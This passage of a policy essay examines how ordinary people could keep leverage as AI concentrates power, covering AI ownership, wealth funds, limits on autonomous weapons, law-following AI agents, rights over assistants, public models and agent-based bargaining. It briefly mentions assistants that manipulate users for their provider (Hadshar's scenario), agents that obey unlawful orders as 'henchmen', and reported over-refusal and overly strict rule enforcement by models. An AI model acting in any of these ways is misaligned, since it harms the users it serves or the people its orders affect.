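Any profits from these machines will belong to shareholders. The richest tenth of American households own most of the shares that households hold, though many other people own some through a pension. Pensions give them a little of the profit but hardly any control, because fund managers usually cast the votes. Even a large shareholder may have little say at a company like Meta, where Mark Zuckerberg holds most of the votes while owning a minority of the shares. Ordinary savers also tend to invest late. Most people could not buy shares in Anthropic before November 2026,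 when it was already one of the most valuable companies in the world.

| Source | Period | Result | Who gained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brynjolfsson and colleagues (surveys) | July 2025 to March 2026 | American consumer surplus rose from $116 billion to $172 billion a year | Users, above all the minority who value AI most |
| Humlum and Vestergaard | To December 2024 | No average effect on Danish pay or hours above 2 per cent | A few workers who changed occupation |
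| Brynjolfsson and colleagues (payrolls) | November 2022 to June 2026 | Total employment up 6 per cent, but a 19 per cent gap for the young in exposed jobs | No group clearly because of AI; young people in exposed jobs fell behind |
| Fairlie and Wu | Summer 2026 | No significant rise in graduate unemployment | No clear gain or loss |
| He and colleagues | January 2024 to April 2026 | Code changes per developer nearly doubled | Unclear, since the study did not measure sales or pay |
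| Tinkoff and colleagues | May to June 2026 | 37 per cent report some effect on earnings, as in 2025 | A minority of organisations |
| The Next Web | 2026 | More than $650 billion of capital spending by five companies | Suppliers now; the owners only if customers keep paying |

### Better off without more leverage

Laura Mack's AI assistant might have given her $124.50 a month in consumer surplus, but her landlord would have accepted only cash for her arrears. An assistant can save its owner money, for example by replacing a paid tutor, and she can spend the savings on rent or a lawyer. A pleasant evening spent learning about astronomy may be worth just as much to her, but it gives her nothing she could withhold from anyone.

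A large surplus can also give leverage to whoever controls access to AI. Someone who would not give up AI for $500 a month has a lot to lose if her provider raises its price or bans her. Competition protects her as long as she can switch, and people in the 2026 survey used an average of 2.6 AI products. The survey asked how much money they would want in exchange for losing all AI tools at once. No single provider could cause a loss that large, although a government order covering every provider could.

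Users could try to pressure a provider by leaving. Most would lose little, because half would give up AI altogether in return for about $11 a month. The provider might not lose much money either, since only a quarter of users had access to a paid subscription, and a company may save money when free users stop asking questions. Regular users, who probably matter more to its business, would find it hardest to leave. A boycott by a few large business customers would probably worry a provider more than one by millions of free users.

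The evidence on jobs supports the case for wide access more than the evidence on consumer surplus does. Employers in the payroll study had more staff in June 2026 than when ChatGPT appeared. Workers as a group therefore still have leverage because employers need them, and they now have AI assistants to help them use it. The exception is young people trying to enter exposed occupations. If the gap keeps widening and spreads to older workers, it will show that employers are learning to do without people whose work they used to need.

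In the hypothetical general strike, the value people get from AI in their private lives would not change what the ruler stood to lose. It would matter to him only if AI also helped them organise, or if they valued it so much that the threat of losing it kept them at work. Capital spending could matter much more, by paying for machines that make the country's output less dependent on people. The data do not show this happening on a large scale by mid-2026, but they do show that the people who use the chatbots are not the ones buying the machines.

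## What would have to be shared besides access

People who use AI without owning the machines depend on companies and governments that may one day no longer need them. Reformers have therefore proposed giving citizens more than an assistant: part ownership of the machines, legal limits on automated force, rights over the assistant, models that no company owns, or a way for millions of assistants to bargain together. Governments and companies might agree to these today because they still need workers, customers and voters. A safeguard is much more valuable if citizens can still use it after that need ends.

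### Owning part of the machines

If an assistant brings its owner little money, shared ownership of AI companies could provide income instead. A public wealth fund would hold shares in the companies and pay every citizen an equal dividend. If the companies earn total profits of Π a year, the fund owns a fraction s of them and there are N citizens, each citizen gets at most sΠ/N. If AI companies earned $1 trillion a year and an American fund owned a tenth of them, its 340 million beneficiaries would get at most about $294 each, less than a tenth of what Laura Mack owed. If automation raised profits tenfold, the maximum would rise to about $2,940, so the dividend could grow as wages shrank.

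Even a government that still needs its citizens' votes can cut such a dividend, as Alaska's did. The state pays residents a yearly sum from its oil fund. In 2016 the governor, who faced a budget deficit, vetoed about half the money, which cut each payment to $1,022. The state's supreme court upheld the veto. In 2018 Alaskans elected a governor who promised the full amount, but later payments have usually stayed below what the old formula would have paid.

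Shares in people's own names are harder to take back. A US law of July 2025 puts $1,000 into an account invested in American shares for each American child born from 2025 to 2028. The children generally can't withdraw the money until the year they turn 18, but then they can sell. When Russia gave its citizens privatisation vouchers in the 1990s, many sold them cheaply, and ownership ended up with a few people. A ban on selling would prevent that, but it would also stop a tenant from selling her shares to pay overdue rent.

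A third form of ownership is a guaranteed allotment of computing power. In *Coasean Bargaining at Scale*, Seb Krier, who works on policy at Google DeepMind but writes in a personal capacity, suggests a basic allotment for everyone, with extra help for legal and democratic matters. He compares it to Sweden's school vouchers. The allotment would help poor people run better agents, but they would depend on a data centre to honour it, and the operator could cancel their credits in seconds. By contrast, taking shares from millions of people would require courts and officials willing to do it, or machines that could do it in their place.

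### Human decisions and machines that refuse

If those who control armies and police can use AI to need fewer people, one response is to limit automated force by law. Such a law could require a person to decide before a machine kills. In November 2026, members of a UN convention on conventional weapons agreed to spend two years developing rules on autonomous weapons but did not agree to negotiate a binding treaty, according to News' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation* (2026). The Red Cross said that 163 states had called for negotiations. The United States, Russia and Israel opposed binding rules, and any one member can block a decision, according to Khaama Press' *UN Talks on Killer Robots End Without Binding Agreement*. Even a treaty might do little for protesters, because the convention, as amended in 2001, does not cover riots and other internal disturbances.

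American proposals come closer to addressing domestic use. MeriTalk's *Democratic Lawmakers Introduce Bills To Curb Pentagon AI Use* describes three Senate bills from 2026. Elissa Slotkin's would bar autonomous systems from carrying out lethal strikes without human authorisation, and Kirsten Gillibrand's would restrict military use of AI for domestic surveillance. Adam Schiff's would keep a designated commander in charge of any use of force by AI-enabled weapons, require records of how the military chose its targets, and protect whistleblowers. It would also ban using AI to profile people based solely on constitutionally protected activities, even when the military is helping another agency.

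Senator Mark Kelly added a provision on human authority over lethal force to the annual defence bill (O'Shaughnessy and Oyer, *Sen. Kelly amendment in defense bill would ensure ‘ultimate human responsibility’*, 2026). A Senate panel approved rules on military AI that summer (Arms Control Association, *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules*, 2026). *Civilian Protection in the Age of Military AI* (Wilbanks and Chappell, 2026) argues that the steps in Congress still leave important gaps in the protection of civilians.

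These rules would keep a human in command, but they would not rule out Arendt's man with the button, since he is human too. Rulers have needed thousands of soldiers to obey them, whereas a president would need only one commander and could choose him for his loyalty. Requiring more people to approve would help if the president did not choose them all. Suppose three officers from separate services had to approve an unlawful order, and each had a 0.7 probability of approving it. If they decided independently, all three would approve about 34 per cent of the time. If the president had picked them for their loyalty, all three might approve almost every time.

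Another approach is to build AI agents that refuse illegal orders. *Law-Following AI* (O'Keefe, Ramakrishnan and colleagues, 2025) argues that AI agents in government should serve their superiors only within the law. *The Law-Following AI Framework* (2025) explains that this idea extends ordinary agency law, under which people who act for someone else must still obey the law themselves.

O'Keefe and colleagues call an agent without this limit an "AI henchman". They imagine a prison warden who punishes a prisoner by forging a doctor's note to stop his medicine, and the prisoner's eyesight is permanently damaged as a result. The prisoner could sue a human warden under American civil rights law and would probably get compensation. He could not sue an AI warden, because the law applies only to persons. In a state with strong legal immunity, he could not sue the state either.

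O'Keefe and colleagues would require AI agents to pass a test before receiving sensitive government powers. Courts could set aside orders from AI henchmen, and Congress could require the government's AI agents to run on chips that accept only certified systems. But a government that tests its own agents can certify whatever it likes. An outside inspector would need access to the system in use, and Anthropic does not have that access to the military's copy of Claude.

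Inspectors would also need a reliable test. *Proceedings of the 2025 Workshop on Law-Following AI* (O'Keefe, Winter and colleagues, 2026) summarises a meeting in Cambridge where more than forty scholars discussed how test questions can leak into training data and how subjective it is to grade legal work. The scholars also worried about agents that apply laws too strictly, including rules that legislators never expected anyone to enforce in full. Few participants disputed that the threat of lawsuits would deter government AI agents less than it deters human officials.

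An agent also has to work out what the law is. It could predict how a court would rule, but some rules that bind a president are unlikely ever to reach a court. Presidents can issue legal interpretations that bind the executive branch, and if agents accepted those, a president could authorise his own orders. If agents followed the courts instead, a single judge might change the behaviour of every agent at once. *Law-Following AI* suggests giving such disputes to panels of judges chosen at random from around the country.

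Law-following AI gives no protection against an oppressive law, however. In Georgia, a law-following machine would presumably have collected Gota Chanturia's protest fines, and a law-following assistant might refuse to help a demonstrator get round the ban on masks. *Law-Following AI* accepts that legal systems probably need some disobedience to develop, and argues much more confidently for binding government agents than private ones. Assistants may already be too obedient, since *Blind Refusal* (2026) reports that language models refuse to help users evade even unjust and illegitimate rules.

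### Rights over the assistant

Legal rights over an assistant are meant to protect people when it runs on systems others control. One such right is privilege, which would stop prosecutors from using a person's conversations with her assistant, much as they can't use her conversations with her lawyer. The ruling on Bradley Heppner's documents suggests that broad protection in the United States would require a new law. Lawyer-client privilege does not cover requests for help with a future crime, and the same exception for AI would expose an organiser planning to block a road wherever that is an offence. Privilege would also do little to protect people from a security service that wants names and doesn't plan to go to court.

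A duty of loyalty would require a provider to act in the user's interest, as a trustee must for a beneficiary. Participants in the Cambridge workshop overwhelmingly agreed that chatbots meet the traditional conditions for such a duty. Under it, a company whose assistant talked users into supporting its own merger, as in Hadshar's scenario, would be breaking the law. People rarely notice disloyal advice, so a regulator would have to test assistants by posing as an ordinary user. Another idea from the workshop was to extend the duty to the general public or even the Constitution. That might prevent some harm to others, but it would give a provider an excuse for working against its user.

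Pattison and colleagues propose that anyone entitled to use a website should ordinarily be able to send an agent instead. The website would have to disclose how it treats agents and could restrict them only to prevent concrete harm, using the least restrictive means available. This would protect customers from a company that blocks their agents simply to avoid losing money.

Due process would similarly require a government or provider to give users notice, reasons and a chance to object to an independent reviewer before cutting off their assistants. The European Union's Digital Services Act already requires companies that host users' content to explain suspensions, though it may not cover every AI assistant. The main objection is that a government can't wait for a hearing while a model is helping attackers. A law could allow an emergency order that expired after three days unless a judge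 renewed it. Under such a law, users of Fable 5 might have got a decision within days instead of waiting nineteen for a settlement.

### Public and cooperative models

A public or cooperative model also addresses the premise about control because it gives people an alternative to private companies. Switzerland produced one in September 2025, when two federal universities and the national supercomputing centre released Apertus. They published the weights of two versions, with 8 billion and 70 billion parameters. At 4 bits per parameter, the smaller takes up 4 GB, which an ordinary laptop can hold, and the larger takes up 35 GB. Apertus was well behind the best commercial models when it came out, and a small country cannot match what the largest companies spend. California passed a law in September 2025 to plan a public computing cluster called CalCompute, but building it depends on money from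 the legislature.

If a government runs the model on its own computers, citizens depend on the state instead of a company. Officials could read users' conversations or change the model's answers without pressuring a company to do it. Apertus largely avoids this problem because anyone can download it, though the Swiss government could still decline to pay for a successor.

A cooperative would let its members own the computers and elect the people who run them. It would have to compete with large companies for chips, and the police could search its premises. Several cooperatives, universities and cities running the same open-weight model would be safer than one national service, because a government would have to close them all.

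### Bargaining through millions of agents

Krier's main proposal responds to the premise that people can't easily turn help with thinking into money and organised power. It builds on the economist Ronald Coase's argument that a polluter and a neighbour could reach a deal without regulation if bargaining were cheap and easy. Usually it is neither, so governments impose general rules. Krier expects AI agents to remove most of the cost of bargaining. A parent whose child has asthma could have her agent charge diesel lorries a fee for using her street. If a factory wanted to increase its emissions, the agents of 10,000 residents could immediately form a coalition and name a single price for accepting the increase.

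Krier suggests a bargaining club for homeowners who face a developer, because one resident might otherwise hold out for an absurd sum. Each member privately enters the least she would accept, and software combines the answers into one take-it-or-leave-it offer. Krier argues that exaggerating gains a member nothing, since everyone gets the same price, and could prevent a deal. That is not quite right if everyone must agree, because the common price then has to match the highest figure, and whoever enters it can raise her own payment. Krier would discourage exaggeration by taxing people on the values they claim.

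The outcome also depends on who has which rights at the start. Suppose, with invented numbers, that extra pollution is worth $1 million a year to a factory and costs each of 10,000 residents $60 a year. If the residents have a right to clean air, the factory has to pay them at least $600,000 a year to pollute, which it can afford. If the factory has a right to pollute, the residents would have to pay it at least $1 million a year to stop, which is more than the pollution costs them, so they get nothing. The factory pollutes in both cases, and better agents would not help the residents in the second.

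Krier acknowledges this and calls the starting rights a "constitutional choice". The proposal would start with the rights that courts have developed over centuries and leave changes to democratic politics. A poor farmer might still sell a right cheaply because he needed cash. In a comment published by Cosmos Institute, a reader adds that the rich would have better agents and could bribe whoever enforced the rules.

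Agents also need access to the places where people trade. *The Coasean Singularity*, a chapter on the economics of AI agents, argues that results will depend on whether agents work within one platform or across several. Obadia (2026) sets out a British research programme on agents that could mobilise, negotiate and verify agreements on people's behalf. The programme may show how much easier agents can make bargaining, but that would not determine who owns what.

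The scheme relies on the state to enforce contracts, and Krier accepts that a ruler can break his promises because nobody has authority over him. Krier's remedies are public records, which make theft harder to hide, and automated auditing. These restrain a ruler only if voters, judges or officials can act on what they reveal. But Krier also expects the state to be gradually automated, which would leave fewer officials to act.

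### What could outlast the need for people

The table compares the safeguards on the assumption that those in power no longer need most people's work, taxes or military service.

| Safeguard | How those in power could end it | What citizens might still have |
|---|---|---|
| Public dividend | Cut it from the budget | Nothing beyond past payments |
| Shares in people's own names | Confiscate or heavily tax them | Income, if courts still protect property |
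| Computing allotment | Stop honouring it | Nothing |
| Human decisions on force | Appoint loyal commanders | The chance that one of them refuses |
| Law-following machines | Retrain them or change the law | Protection from unlawful orders |
| Rights over the assistant | Ignore or replace the judges | Little without independent courts |
| Downloaded public model | Seize computers, stop new releases | An ageing model that still works |
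| Bargaining through agents | Refuse to deal or to enforce contracts | Deals that citizens keep voluntarily |

Only a downloaded model keeps working without the cooperation of the powerful, but it gives its owner little leverage over them. The other safeguards depend on someone enforcing the law against whoever is in charge, so limits on automated force matter most. Machines that refused unlawful orders would also refuse to seize people's shares unlawfully. But a ruler who could rewrite the law could make the seizure lawful, so citizens would also need a secure vote and a constitution that was hard to amend.

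Citizens can demand such limits only while their refusal to cooperate still hurts those in power. The ruler in the hypothetical general strike gave way only while people produced much of the output, so a concession they win then is worth much more if he can't withdraw it later. For the reasons in Acemoglu and Robinson's model, citizens should also be wary of a generous dividend offered instead of a say over the law and the machines that enforce it.

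Rights granted early also have time to gain defenders. Shareholders can organise to protect their dividends, and judges can build precedents. A rule that military robots must refuse unlawful orders is easiest to pass before an army has bought any, when human soldiers could still resist a government that tried to evade it.

The case for waiting is that lawmakers may write bad rules for machines they don't yet understand. O'Keefe and colleagues have no agreed legal definition of an AI agent, and they worry that strict tests could slow useful work in government. They propose starting with a minimal policy that prevents the worst abuses and correcting its faults later. Those corrections depend on citizens still having enough influence over legislators. The UN talks on autonomous weapons are due to continue until 2028, and armies can keep buying such weapons in the meantime.
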